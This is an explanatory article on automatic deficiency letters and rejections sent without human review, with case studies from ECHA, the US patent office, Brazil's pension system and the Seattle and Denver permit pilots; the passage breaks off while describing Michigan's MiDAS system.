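# Automatic deficiency letters: AI rejections sent without human review, and how to contest and audit them

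## What is an automatic deficiency letter, and where is it used?

A deficiency letter tells an applicant that an application is incomplete or fails a stated requirement, and usually offers a chance to correct it. Public bodies send such letters about building permits, patents, pensions, visas, loans and chemical registrations. Traditionally an official read the file and wrote or signed the letter, but software can now do some or all of that work. An automatic deficiency letter is a deficiency letter or rejection that a system sends without a person reviewing the case. Data protection law uses a related term, "solely automated decision", for a decision in which no person had a meaningful part.

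"Automatic" covers both old and new technology, from a web form that rejects blank fields to a model trained on millions of documents. The consequence of a notice usually matters more to the applicant than the technology behind it. Some notices only need to be read, but one that sets a 14-day deadline can lead to the loss of a licence.

### From filing to acceptance or lapse

A typical case is a loan application to the US Department of Agriculture's Rural Utilities Service, which lends money to companies that build broadband networks in rural areas. Its rules, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), require eighteen categories of material for a complete application, including a map of the proposed service area, a network design certified by a professional engineer, two years of audited accounts and a legal opinion on the applicant's ability to take on the loan.

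The company files all this through an online system. If the proposed service areas are eligible, the agency checks that the application contains all required documents and data before anyone judges it on its merits. This is called a completeness check. This particular rule also requires the agency to check whether the information is of adequate quality for further analysis. Counting attachments is easy to automate, but deciding whether a network diagram is good enough to analyse takes judgment, which is much harder to write down as a rule.

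If the file passes, the applicant gets a written notice that it is complete. This does not guarantee funding, because the agency still has to evaluate whether the project is financially and technically feasible. If the file fails, the applicant gets a written notice with detailed reasons. The section (7 CFR 1738.203) sets no cure period, the time allowed to correct a deficiency before the application lapses or the agency rejects it.

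Under an older version of the rule, 7 CFR 1738.205, the agency would inform the applicant that the application "has been rejected" and explain why. LegalFix's *Notification of completeness* preserves this wording. The department rewrote and renumbered these sections in March 2020, in the Federal Register's *Rural Broadband Loans, Loan/Grant Combinations, and Loan Guarantees* (2020). The current text no longer uses the word "rejected", which leaves open what happens to the application next.

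Other rules set deadlines for completing an application. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Procedures for Deficient Applications*, the state authority emails the applicant about whatever is missing. The applicant then has 14 days to supply it through the online portal, with 7 more if necessary, and the authority emails its approval or denial. A different Rural Utilities Service loan rule, in CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations, gives the agency 10 working days to decide whether a package is complete and the borrower 90 working days to fill the gaps. After that, the agency may return the package, and the borrower may submit it again. An email that sits in a spam folder for ten days uses up most of the first Illinois deadline but only a small part of the federal one.

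The letters come in several kinds. A request for more information keeps the application open, as the first Illinois email does. A rejection for incompleteness returns or closes the application without a decision on its merits, so the applicant can normally file again, though this takes time and sometimes requires a second fee. A refusal means the agency has considered the merits and decided that the applicant does not qualify.

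These labels don't reliably show how serious the consequences are. The appeal file in case A-014-2021 describes a registration with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which registers chemicals for the EU market. ECHA issued a positive completeness decision on the registration in July 2014, then rejected it as incomplete in September 2021 because the company had not paid a top-up fee by the deadline. ECHA also barred the company from using its registration number, and the company lost a registration it had held for seven years.

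Applicants who disagree with a letter may be able to ask for reconsideration, in which the body that sent it takes a fresh look at the case, or appeal to a separate unit, tribunal or court.

### Two ways for a check to go wrong

An objection is unfounded if the application meets the requirement, the requirement does not apply, or the authority has waived it. Josélia de Brito, a former sugarcane worker in northeast Brazil, received one when she claimed her retirement benefits through the government's mandatory app. The system instantly rejected her claim because it had identified her as a man, according to a Rest of World report excerpted in Social Security News' *A Preview Of What AI Could Do For Social Security* (2025).

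A missed deficiency is a defect that the system fails to flag. ECHA requires companies to enter the chemical name of their substance in a particular field, and it warns in *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) that "not available" does not count as a complete entry. A program that tests only whether the field contains text would accept it.

A stricter check catches more real defects but also raises more unfounded objections. An unfounded objection is easier to notice than a missed deficiency, because the applicant receives a letter and may dispute it. A missed deficiency produces no letter and is found only if someone later opens the file. An audit, in which people regularly re-examine a sample of cases to measure and correct the system's errors, therefore has to include applications that the system passed.

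### Four degrees of automation

Systems differ in how far the software goes before a person steps in:

1. The applicant runs a pre-submission check, an automated check before filing that has no legal effect.
2. The system drafts a letter, or part of one, and an official sends it.
3. The system sends a notice on its own, and the notice has no legal effect.
4. The system sends a letter that starts a deadline or ends the application.

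ECHA lets companies check their registration files, or dossiers, before submitting them. Companies prepare the dossiers in IUCLID, a program with a Validation assistant that lists missing items. ECHA advises them to run the assistant on the substance data first and again on the finished dossier. CIRS's *ECHA Delivers the First Results of Enhanced Completeness Check* explains that the assistant replicates the automatic part of the agency's completeness check. A company can therefore find and fix those failures before any deadline is running. A dossier that passes the assistant's checks can still be found incomplete, because ECHA's staff examine other parts of it by hand and the assistant cannot reproduce their judgement.

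A tool at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a partial example of the second degree. The AI inventory of HHS, the US health department, describes it as checking the language of deficiency letters. The FDA started the project in September 2023 and is building the tool in-house, using past submissions as data. It expects the tool to save staff time and so help it meet its obligations under MDUFA, the user-fee programme for medical devices. The inventory lists the tool as in acquisition or development, with no implementation date, and classes it as affecting neither rights nor safety. That classification seems fair as long as the tool only checks wording and an official still decides which deficiencies to raise.

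The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) divides the work similarly, but for classifications rather than letters. Its Class ACT tool, launched in March 2026, assigns classes and search codes to trademark applications, and human examining attorneys review the output before it takes effect, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda*.

### The US patent office's search notices

The USPTO also ran the best-described system of the third degree, the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program, or ASAP!. To be patented, an invention must be new and non-obvious, so an examiner searches for prior art, which is earlier publications that disclose the invention or come close to it. The pilot sent applicants the results of an AI search before an examiner began reviewing the application. Applicants could join from 20 October 2025 by filing a petition on the same day as the application.

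USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025) describes an AI tool that searches for documents similar to a patent application. The tool uses the application's classification (its place in a standard scheme of technical fields), technical description, abstract, and claims, which define what the patent would cover. It searches databases that include US patents, published US applications and a collection of foreign patent documents. The applicant then receives an Automated Search Results Notice listing up to ten documents in descending order of relevance, with a search string for retrieving the US ones. The office trained the underlying models on patent texts, classifications, citations between documents and human ratings of similarity, but left out the names of applicants, inventors and owners to reduce bias.

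Applicants do not have to reply to the search notice because it goes out before examination. Section 132 of the US patent statute governs the formal notice an applicant gets when an examiner rejects a claim or raises an objection, and the USPTO does not treat the search notice as a section 132 notification. The search notice sets no period for reply, according to the USPTO programme page, and an applicant can ignore it without penalty. The application still goes to an examiner, who considers the ten documents like any others in the office's files and need not cite them. An applicant alarmed by the list can amend the claims early, ask for examination to be delayed, or abandon the application and recover the search fee and any excess-claims fees.

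Although the notice itself has no legal effect, knowing what is in it can have some. Pfeiper, Pollack and Werber (2026), in *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee*, point out that US applicants must disclose material information they know of, whatever its source. Once a lawyer has read the notice, it is therefore prudent to assess each listed document. An early amendment also becomes part of the public record and may matter in a later infringement suit.

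Few applicants took part. The USPTO first planned to accept at least 1,600 applications, then doubled the target to 3,200. It also waived the petition fee from 23 March 2026 and, as USPTO (2026) announced, moved the closing date from 20 April to 1 June. On 16 April the office's web page showed 169 petitions received and 76 granted, about 2 percent of the enlarged target, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). That count may have been out of date, since Osha Attorneys' *ASAP!* (2026) gave the same numbers from the office's dashboard weeks before the April deadline. The programme has since closed.

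IPWatchdog attributes the low turnout to doubts about the quality of the results. It cites one attorney who judged three of the ten documents in a notice barely relevant and the other seven useless. One notice is weak evidence, and the fee, the filing-day petition and the required file format may equally have discouraged applicants. An applicant who receives a useless list loses only the time spent reading it.

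### Letters that start a deadline or end the application

An error in a letter of the fourth degree has far more serious consequences. ECHA's completeness check is an example. After a first failure, ECHA places a letter in the company's online task box, listing the failures and a deadline, and the company has one chance to submit a complete dossier. After a second failure, ECHA rejects the submission. A new registrant gets no registration number and no refund of a fee already invoiced, but it may start again with a new dossier. A company updating an existing registration keeps its number, but the update does not enter the database.

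Software does only part of this check. In 2016 ECHA added manual verification by staff for elements that a program cannot test (Food Packaging Forum, 2016). Staff now look at the identity of the substance, the reasons a company gives for leaving out required data, proposals for tests on vertebrate animals and several other areas. At this stage they check whether the required information is actually there, but do not assess its scientific quality. A letter based on staff findings is not strictly automatic, even though the procedure is largely automated.

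Between June 2016 and February 2017, ECHA asked for better information on 329 dossiers, 20 percent of those its staff had verified, according to early figures in Teknoscienze's *REACH NEWS*. On the second attempt, 95 percent passed and ECHA rejected the rest. Without a cure period, ECHA would have rejected about 310 dossiers that passed once companies revised them. The figures do not show how many of its objections were sound, because a company facing a deadline may well add a paragraph it thinks unnecessary just to get through.

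Finland's company registry has automated only approvals, although registries' short forms and precise rules would seem to suit automatic rejections. *Beslut om införande av automatiserat beslutsförfarande* (2023), which the registry published under its Swedish name, Patent- och registerstyrelsen, allows the system to record certain electronic notices from January 2024 without an official's approval. These notices concern changes of board members, managing directors and auditors. The system may decide a case only if it can enter the details in the register exactly as the company filed them. An official handles any case where the outcome would be a dismissal or a refusal, as well as notices with contradictory details or details that the registry has reason to doubt. Patent- och registerstyrelsen (2024) kept the same exclusion in a decision on another type of notice. Canada similarly bars automated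 tools from refusing an application.

Brazil has gone the other way. Its National Social Security Institute (INSS) handles pensions, maternity pay and other benefits, and receives more than 700,000 new applications a month. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) describes its automated system, drawing mainly on two government audits. An applicant files through an app or website. The system compares the applicant's answers with the legal rules and with a national register of jobs and contributions, then grants the benefit, refuses it or passes the case to an official. It decided 2 percent of applications by itself in January 2021 and 45 percent in December 2022. In 2022 it made about 1.3 million decisions and refused more than 800,000 applications, over four times as many as in 2021. If the two counts cover the same cases, around three in five automatic decisions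 were refusals.

One of the most common grounds for refusal comes from a yes-or-no question on Brazil's application for urban maternity pay, which asks whether the applicant has taken leave from work. Answering "no" triggers an automatic refusal. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and the system issued 51,883 of the 2022 refusals without an official. Brazil's federal comptroller concluded that applicants could take the question to mean leaving work for good, a misunderstanding that human assistance would have prevented. A deficiency letter with a cure period would also have caught many of these cases. The Brazilian system instead refused claims outright, including a retirement claim that it refused within six minutes, a case reported in the national press.

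Officials do not necessarily do better. Brazil's federal court of accounts found faults in 10.94 percent of automatic refusals from January to May 2024, against 13.20 percent of manual refusals from 2023, as Correio da Manhã (2025) reported. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and officials get the harder cases. Still, with hundreds of thousands of refusals a year, a fault rate of one in nine affects a great many people. INSS aimed to decide 55 percent of concluded applications automatically by the end of 2025. A later audit by the court found no significant progress towards a related goal of 50 percent automatic grants, according to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS*.

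### Fixed rules, machine learning or generative AI?

The Finnish registry uses fixed rules that officials wrote in advance. The automatic part of ECHA's check appears to work the same way, since companies can run it themselves and get the same failures. The American patent search uses machine learning, so it ranks results using patterns learned from training data rather than written rules. The FDA's tool also relies on a model of some kind, but the inventory entry does not identify it as generative AI, the type of model that composes new text.

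Brazil's system is harder to classify. Dataprev, the state-owned company that built it, presented it in 2019 under the name Isaac and said it combined machine learning with optical character recognition, which turns images of documents into text. An INSS spokesperson told Rest of World, in comments reproduced by The Living Library, that each automated decision is based on specified legal criteria and follows clear rules. Both descriptions could be true if a learned model reads the documents and fixed rules decide the claim. The maternity refusals look like the result of a crude fixed rule. Nicolás and Sampaio requested details under Brazil's access-to-information law, but the authorities denied the request, citing system security.

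There is no well-documented public case of generative AI independently sending deficiency letters or rejections with legal effect. The nearest machine-learning case is Brazil's, where the refusals clearly have legal effect but the model's role in them is unproven. The denied request is a reason not to infer too much from this absence, because an agency that will not describe its system could be using almost any technology.

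## What is gained by sending letters automatically?

The main argument for automatic deficiency letters is speed. In a busy office, a file can wait weeks or months before an official opens it, while software can run many of the same checks within minutes of filing. Supporters make three other arguments. A program applies the same rule to every file, so similar applications should get similar letters. Officials who no longer chase missing forms can spend their time on harder questions. Finally, an applicant who gets a deficiency letter can still fix the application, so the letter does less harm than a refusal and an agency can tolerate more errors in it.

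Julia Richman applied for a permit to renovate her Denver house in 2022, and the city did not look at the application from March until about October, according to CBS Colorado's *Denver resident's permitting problems helped forge city's relationship with new AI software*. Meanwhile she paid rent on top of a mortgage, and the cost of the house went up by 20 percent. With an automatic letter, she could have learned of any missing document in March. The letter would not have gotten a complete application reviewed sooner, because the city had too few reviewers, as she explained in Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development* (2026). Richman now works for Clariti, a company that sells permit-checking software.

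Building permits provide the best evidence on these arguments, because several North American cities are testing software that looks for missing documents and building code violations. The tools described below do not send letters; applicants run them before filing, or staff see the results. But an automatic letter would depend on the same kind of check, so the error rates matter here even if a mistake does less harm before filing.

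### Seattle's completeness checks

An application for a construction permit in Seattle goes through two stages. At intake, staff check whether it is complete. In plan review, several teams compare the design with the land-use and building codes. Staff can send the application back at either stage, and each round takes about a month. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* gives medians of 2.6 rounds at intake and 3.7 in plan review for small residential projects such as townhouses, single-family homes and backyard cottages.

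From March to October 2025, the city tested whether the tool CivCheck could reduce the number of rounds. During the test, Clariti bought the start-up behind the tool. CivCheck uses AI to read plans and forms and convert them into structured data. Fixed rules then use the data to check, for instance, whether the file includes a geotechnical report or whether the site plan has a north arrow. The AI can misread a drawing, but the rules always produce the same result from the same data.

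For the intake test, CivCheck's employees set up 34 completeness checks and ran 29 past applications through them. City staff had recently screened the same applications by hand and logged 90 reasons for sending them back. The 34 checks did not cover 35 of those reasons. The tool found 48 of the other 55, or 87 percent.

The City of Seattle's public summary, *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026), describes the completeness checks as 87 percent accurate. That figure is the share of known, in-scope defects that the tool found. The tool found 53 percent of all 90 objections that staff raised, so applicants who had fixed everything on its list would still have faced nearly half of them.

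The tool also flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey, which maps the height and slope of the ground. The city normally requires a survey in such cases, but the intake official had waived it for all four, so the objections were unfounded. Together with the 48 correct objections, that makes 52, of which about 8 percent were unfounded. The unfounded objections affected 4 of the 29 applications, or 14 percent. By the city's account, the tool found no real defect at intake that staff had overlooked.

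### The basement on a steep site

The city explains one of the four waivers. The site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but the work was only inside an existing basement. Intake staff dropped the requirement after consulting the geotechnical team, who confirmed that the work was unrelated to the slopes.

The tool applied the general rule correctly. An official noticed that the rule served no purpose in this case and asked a specialist. If the check had triggered an automatic letter, it would have gone out before that conversation. The applicant would then have had to pay for a survey or persuade someone at the city that the project didn't need one.

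Seattle suggests two remedies. CivCheck could refine its checks, or the city could let an application proceed if it passes most of them. A refined rule might exempt work that stays inside an existing building, which would have handled the basement correctly. But someone has to think of each exception in advance, and unusual projects are the hardest to anticipate. Letting applications proceed with a few failed checks is more robust, but it is incompatible with an automatic letter that stops an application over a single missing document.

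An architect whom the city interviewed said that drawings do not repeat the whole building code and show only what is needed to demonstrate compliance. So a program may report that it cannot find the evidence for a simple project that a reviewer can see obviously complies. Another architect's only concern was being able to reach a person who could override the tool in unusual cases.

### From single checks to whole letters

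The second part of the pilot covered plan review. Reviewers did their normal zoning and structural reviews of 57 applications, then looked at CivCheck's results. CivCheck's employees had set up 67 checks on things such as building height, smoke alarms and stair width. The tool produced 1,262 results for these applications.

The tool's results matched the reviewers' decisions in 91.7 percent of checks. In 6.4 percent it passed something the reviewer wanted corrected (a missed deficiency), and in 1.9 percent it failed something the reviewer approved (an unfounded objection). The city calls missed deficiencies "false positives" and unfounded objections "false negatives" because it treats a pass, rather than an objection, as the positive result.

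Each applicant receives one letter about the whole application, so unfounded objections in 1.9 percent of checks add up. The 57 applications had 1,262 checks, an average of about 22.1 each. At 1.9 percent, that is about 0.42 unfounded objections per application, or roughly two for every five applications.

Some applications would get several unfounded objections and others none. If errors are independent and each check has a 0.981 chance of raising no unfounded objection, the chance that all 22.1 checks raise none is 0.981^22.1, or about 0.65. About 35 percent of applications would therefore get at least one.

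Errors are probably not independent, because an unusual design or a poor scan is likely to cause several mistakes in the same file. The average would still be 0.42 errors per application, but fewer than 35 percent of applications would be affected, and those applicants would typically have more errors to dispute.

Adding checks increases the share of applications that receive at least one unfounded objection. At the same error rate, 50 checks per application would raise that share to about 62 percent. To keep it down to 5 percent with 22 checks, the tool would need an error rate of about 0.23 percent per check, roughly an eighth of the rate Seattle measured.

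By the same calculation, the automated checks would miss about 1.4 deficiencies per application, and about 77 percent of applications would have at least one missed deficiency. An applicant who passed every automated check could easily still receive a list of corrections from a reviewer. The city recommends explaining to applicants what a pass does and does not mean.

The most useful figure for someone holding a letter would be the share of objections that are unfounded. That share is unknown for plan review because the city does not report how many checks the tool marked as failed. If the tool marked 10 percent of the 1,262 checks as failed, it raised about 126 objections, and the 24 or so unfounded ones would be nearly a fifth of them. If it marked 20 percent as failed, they would be about a tenth.

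### How far to trust the accuracy figures

The city's second measure of agreement counts every result that reviewers didn't comment on as agreement. They commented on 86 of the 1,262 results, so the city counted the other 1,176 as agreement. But a reviewer who didn't bother to comment would leave the same record as one who agreed. If the 91.7 percent figure covers the same checks, it implies about 105 disagreements, and reviewers would have let at least 19 results that conflicted with their own decisions pass without comment.

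CivCheck's employees entered the application data themselves. They also adjusted the checks during the test to match the reviewers' interpretations, and accuracy improved as they did. Further adjustment might improve it more, as the city expects. But because they tuned the tool partly to the reviewers who were judging it, it could perform worse on new applications.

The projects were also relatively easy to check. Seattle limited the pilot to small homes under its residential code, which is simpler than the code for larger buildings. All 29 applications in the intake test had eventually passed, so the sample left out anyone who gave up after a first letter. The city used its own reviewers' decisions as the correct answers throughout and did not have a second reviewer check the same files, so some of the tool's apparent errors may have been staff mistakes.

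### Minutes instead of weeks?

CivCheck did not speed up any real permit during the pilot. The city used the histories of past applications to estimate how long they would have taken in two scenarios where applicants corrected certain errors before filing.

At intake, Scenario A assumes the tool performs the 34 checks from the pilot, and Scenario B assumes it can perform every completeness check that staff do. For plan review, Scenario A removes one zoning review and one structural review, while Scenario B removes a whole round.

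| City of Seattle's estimates | Actual | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days to pass intake | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Average rounds at intake | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Median days to pass plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Median rounds of plan review | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

Scenario A saves more than three weeks at intake using checks that already exist. The 46-day saving the city highlights comes from Scenario B, which nobody has tested. To save 46 days, the city would have to automate the checks behind the 35 out-of-scope objections, but its staff sometimes found it hard even to define which projects needed which documents.

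Plan review would speed up much less. On average, six teams work in parallel, and a round ends only when the slowest team finishes, so faster zoning reviews don't help if drainage review takes longer. Finding some defects early may not save a round either, because one remaining defect is enough to send the application back.

Both scenarios assume that applicants fix every error the tool finds, and neither counts the time they spend doing so. The actual figures include time when the application was with the applicant, but not time spent on corrections before filing. Part of the saving may therefore be work that applicants do earlier. Homebuilders may still prefer this, since spending two days fixing a drawing is better than waiting a month to learn that it needs fixing.

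Public claims have been more optimistic than the model's estimates. In 2025 the mayor's office said the pilot could cut housing review cycles by half or more, according to GeekWire's *Seattle to deploy AI to speed up housing and small business permit*. The city's later estimates show a reduction of that size only at intake in Scenario B. For plan review, the number of rounds falls by 9 percent in one scenario and 27 percent in the other. Clariti's *How Seattle is Using AI to Address the Root Cause of Permit* advertises a projected saving of 81 days per permit at intake, although the median application in the city's sample spent 54.5 days there. The company may have used an average or a different sample, but the city's report gives no such figure.

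Bellevue, near Seattle, has published a similar estimate for a tool called Govstream.ai. The share of applications that are complete on first submission could rise from 22 percent to 67 percent if applicants responded to the tool's advice (City of Bellevue, 2026). The 67 percent figure comes from replaying 276 permits from 2025 through the software, so it doesn't measure what applicants have actually done.

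### Do like cases get like letters?

Inconsistency is a weakness of manual review. Two officials can read an ambiguous requirement differently, and applicants can't know which one will open their file. Seattle argues that giving everyone the same information would help inexperienced applicants and reduce the scope for reviewer bias. Kingston, Ontario, also gives consistency as a reason for using an AI check during permit intake (City of Kingston, *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes for building permit*).

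Seattle's pilot did not test this argument. A test would require giving the same applications to several officials, measuring how often they disagreed, and comparing their decisions with the tool's. Any experienced official might have waived the four surveys, in which case the tool treated unlike cases alike. Or other officials might have insisted on the surveys, and the four applicants were lucky. The basement waiver at least seems right on its merits, since a specialist team approved it.

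A consistent rule also repeats any mistake across all similar cases. Brazil's confusing question about maternity leave, for example, led to tens of thousands of refusals, whereas an official who misreads a form affects only their own cases. But a uniform error is easier to find and correct once somebody looks for it, because every affected case has the same cause.

Writing the rules down may be worth more than automating them. To configure CivCheck, Seattle's staff had to say exactly when each document was necessary, which exposed unclear requirements. Applicants also complained that corrections often cited requirements they had not known about. One architect's first request was a list of what triggers each requirement. The city has since started mapping these triggers across five departments, according to the City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle’s Permitting Process*. Such a list would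 help applicants even if no software used it, and one permit reviewer told the city that checklists could improve applications with or without AI.

### Where the saved staff time goes

Thirteen of Seattle's permit reviewers answered a survey after the test. Eleven agreed that CivCheck would help applicants submit more complete applications. Only seven expected fewer rounds of review, while five neither agreed nor disagreed. One reviewer liked being able to spot common minor corrections quickly and concentrate on complicated code issues. Structural reviewers were more sceptical about AI's ability to assess complex engineering.

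These are opinions, since the pilot did not measure staff time. In plan review, staff did their full review before looking at the tool, so the pilot could hardly have shown a saving there. The software would also need staff to run it. Seattle estimates that a live trial would need a manager at three-quarters time, with occasional help from specialists to adjust the checks. Full deployment would need a full-time manager at first, then one at half to three-quarters time. Some of the work would move to applicants, who would have to confirm that the AI had found the right information in their plans. One architect objected to taking over screening that the city does now.

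In Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* (2026), Robert Peek, who directs development systems performance at Denver's permitting office, said that even 5 to 10 minutes per application would be a huge time saving for staff. The city receives close to 1,000 applications a month, so staff would save roughly 83 to 167 hours each month, or at most the time of about one full-time employee. The five-year contract for the tool allows spending of up to $4.6 million, or up to $920,000 a year on average. On those numbers, shorter intake checks alone would not justify the cost, so the tool would also have to reduce repeat submissions.

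Saved time does not automatically go to harder cases, either. Denver's planning department went from 310 budgeted positions in 2025 to 251 in 2026, after a budget deficit led to layoffs. If a tool saves one position's worth of time in a department that has lost 59, the remaining staff are likely to use that time to keep up with ordinary work. When the council approved the contract by ten votes to one, Councilmember Sarah Parady asked the city to check the results after a year, because the money could otherwise pay for staff, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract* (2026).

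### What Denver has measured

In late 2024, Denver planned to spend $1.3 million on an AI platform that could cut review times by half or more, with the first tools ready by the following summer (The Real Deal, *Denver to employ AI to cut project review times in half*, 2024). The city instead signed the CivCheck contract in 2026 and has since launched the tool for applicants to use before they file, but staff still review every application.

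The main goal is to raise the share of applications accepted in the first round to 80 percent. City officials have given the starting point as 37 percent, 38 percent and roughly 30 percent on different occasions, perhaps because they were counting different kinds of review. Denver will need to choose one figure before it can measure improvement. The 37 percent figure covers 2025 and predates the new permitting office's more focused approach, according to Denver7, so it may be an outdated baseline.

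To support the purchase, Peek cited results from cities he said were already using such tools, including Honolulu, Vancouver, New York and Seattle. He reported 99 percent alignment with reviewers' expectations, up to 70 percent less reviewer time, and intake checks that took under 10 minutes instead of about 30. Seattle, however, measured 91.7 percent agreement in plan review, recorded no change in reviewer time, and never put the tool into live use.

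Denver's permit reviews were already getting faster before the tool launched. The share finished within 180 days rose from 77 percent in 2025 to 88 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Denver7's *Woman who faced months-long wait with Denver permitting now part of company*. CBS Colorado's *Denver may have solved its permitting application issues by integrating AI technology* reported that approval of a major residential project took 160 days on average in the month the tool went live, over three months less than in April. The tool had been running for a few weeks at most, so it cannot explain much of that drop. Any later comparison will have to separate the tool's effect from the earlier trend.

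Denver plans to track the number of review rounds and the share of projects accepted the first time. Both are sensible measures of speed, but neither would reveal unfounded objections. An applicant who pays for an unnecessary survey because the tool's list included one, and then passes in the first round, would count as a success. Someone who abandons the project after reading the list would not appear in the figures.

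### Virginia's faster permits came first

Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality has cut its average permit time from 339 days to about 115, which its director, Michael Rolband, credits to operational improvements. StateTech's *Virginia DEQ Uses AI to Speed Environmental Permit Reviews* (2026) reports these figures in an article about the department's new AI tool, but the tool was not yet in use in July 2026. It had only completed a proof of concept and was awaiting final approvals.

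The 339-day average dates from before 2022, when Rolband joined the department, according to WYDaily (2024). That year the department created a tracking platform that lets applicants, staff and the public follow each permit. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *VA’s PEEP is a Gold Star Example of Permit Efficiency* presents the platform as a model for other agencies and cites a 70 percent improvement in processing times. Tracking shows managers where applications are stuck so they can deal with the cause, and it does not require a program to judge whether an application is complete.

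Virginia turned to AI because, according to Rolband, these improvements could not make the department any faster. The department expects many more wetlands applications as federal rules change, and wants to handle them without hiring more staff. The tool compares an application with a checklist for its permit type, marks the results in colour and cites the legal provision behind each objection. The citation is useful because an applicant who knows which rule is at issue can check whether it applies. Rolband says the testing has gone phenomenally, but the department has published no error rates.

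Seattle is a smaller example of improvement without AI. The city reports that it now approves more than 20 percent of applications at the first review, up from 1 percent. CivCheck cannot have contributed, because applicants have never used it to prepare a live application.

### Does it help that the applicant can correct the error?

A correctable notice is clearly better than a refusal, as the European chemical registrations and the Brazilian maternity claims show. But an official can also give people a chance to correct their applications, so this favors automation only if a program can do it with less time or money. To some extent it can, since it can recheck a file many times, while each new round takes up an official's time. Repeated checks are not free, however. Seattle expects the price to depend partly on how often applicants run the tool, and it has considered charging them after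 the first several uses.

The argument for automatic letters is also strongest when the defect is real. An applicant can add a missing signature in a minute, but one who receives an unfounded objection has to supply something unnecessary or convince the agency that the objection is wrong, and may lose the application if a deadline passes first.

Seattle recommended a live trial of completeness checks that applicants could choose to run before filing. The checks would have no legal force, and applications would still go through the normal process. Seattle left out the building-code checks because their effect was harder to predict and applicants might misunderstand what a pass meant. Nearly all of the 20 people it interviewed had little tolerance for errors, and nearly all said that making the tool optional would ease their concerns. They had seen only a demonstration with the AI switched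 off, so their views are more about the idea than the product. Toronto has taken the same approach with an online self-check for building permits, which it launched in August (City of Toronto, 2026).

A pre-submission check provides most of the speed that supporters want from automatic letters, since applicants see the defects before they file. But letters also reach applicants who wouldn't use an optional tool because they don't know about it or don't trust it. Many of them may be the inexperienced people who need it most. An agency could reach them by running the checks on every new application and automatically sending the results as advice, with no deadline. The US patent office did this with its search notices. The applicant in the basement case could then have ignored the request for a survey until an official had looked at the plans.

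## What can a wrong letter do to an applicant?

An applicant who receives an unfounded objection can comply with it, dispute it or ignore it. Ignoring it is safe only if nothing happens at the deadline, so how much the applicant loses depends mostly on the consequences the rules attach to the letter.

### Lapsed applications and lost places in the queue

The worst outcome is usually a lapse. If the rules close an application when the applicant doesn't answer, an unfounded objection can end a good application without anyone deciding that it was bad. The agency then records the file as closed for lack of response, whether the objection was right or wrong. Three weeks in hospital would be enough to make an applicant miss the Illinois deadline, even with its extension.

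An applicant who can file again may still lose the original filing date. A patent application's filing date determines which publications count as prior art, so anything published between the first filing and the second can defeat a patent claim that would have been valid under the original date. If a pension is paid from the date of application, the pensioner loses the payments for the time between the two applications. If a programme funds applicants in order of arrival until the money runs out, someone who refiles a month later may get nothing.

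Even an applicant who answers on time and keeps the filing date still has to wait for someone to look at the answer, which would take about another month in Seattle.

### A fee for each failed check

The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which includes Canberra, charges applicants whose development applications fail the completeness check. The first submission is free, and the fee then depends on how many failure notices the planning authority issues. The ACT Government's *Planning Lease Administration Building Services Fees and Charges 2026-27* lists these amounts, to which the last column adds the difference between each step and the one before:

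| Failure notices | Listed fee (A$) | Increase (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 240.98 | 240.98 |
| Second | 719.12 | 478.14 |
| Third | 1,680.59 | 961.47 |
| Fourth | 3,597.03 | 1,916.44 |
| Each additional notice | 1,909.99 | |

The listed fees could be running totals or separate charges. They are probably running totals, because each increase is roughly double the one before and the last nearly equals the charge for each additional notice. In that case, four failures cost A$3,597.03 in total. If the authority charges each fee separately, they cost A$6,237.72.

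The fees are large for small projects. The basic application fee for work costing A$10,000 is about A$219, less than the fee for a single failure notice. The amount charged depends on the number of notices, regardless of who made the mistake. The schedule doesn't indicate that software performs the check, but an unfounded objection from a program would cost the applicant as much as one from an official. An authority that charges this way collects money from its own errors unless it refunds the fee.

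The ACT Government explains that the authority tells applicants why an application failed and invoices the failure fees once it accepts the application. Withdrawing doesn't help an applicant who still wants to build, because anyone who submits substantially the same proposal within three months must pay the old failure fees before the authority will accept it. A formal request to reconsider a development decision costs A$413.08. Even if an applicant could use that route to contest one unfounded failure notice, it would cost more than the disputed fee.

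Under the ACT Government's *Planning (Fees) Determination 2026* (2026), the authority charges nothing for a request for further information once it has accepted an application, even if the application has a major deficiency. So a missing report can cost an applicant hundreds of dollars if the authority notices it at the completeness check, but nothing if it notices a few weeks later. The territory offers a free meeting before submission, where applicants can ask an official what their project needs.

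### Giving up

Some applicants will decide the project is no longer worth the trouble. A homeowner who wants a A$10,000 deck may give up after a failure notice, a fee and another month's wait. Agencies have trouble counting these people because a withdrawn application looks like a change of plans. They also can't tell from an unanswered letter whether the applicant meant to reply or never saw it.

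Automation can let a bad rule go unnoticed for longer. An official who sends the same pointless request ten times in a week may start to question the rule, and can waive it in the meantime. When a program sends the letters, nobody at the agency has to read them. Brazil's maternity refusals multiplied in this way, and in Seattle, where staff waived four surveys, a program would have demanded all of them. Losing that discretion matters most when an agency treats an applicant's silence as an answer, as Michigan's unemployment agency did.

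### Michigan treated silence as fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, looked for people who had received unemployment benefits they were not entitled to. It opened in October 2013, and the state let it decide fraud cases automatically until August 2015. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked:

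1. The system compared employers' wage reports with claimants' records and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
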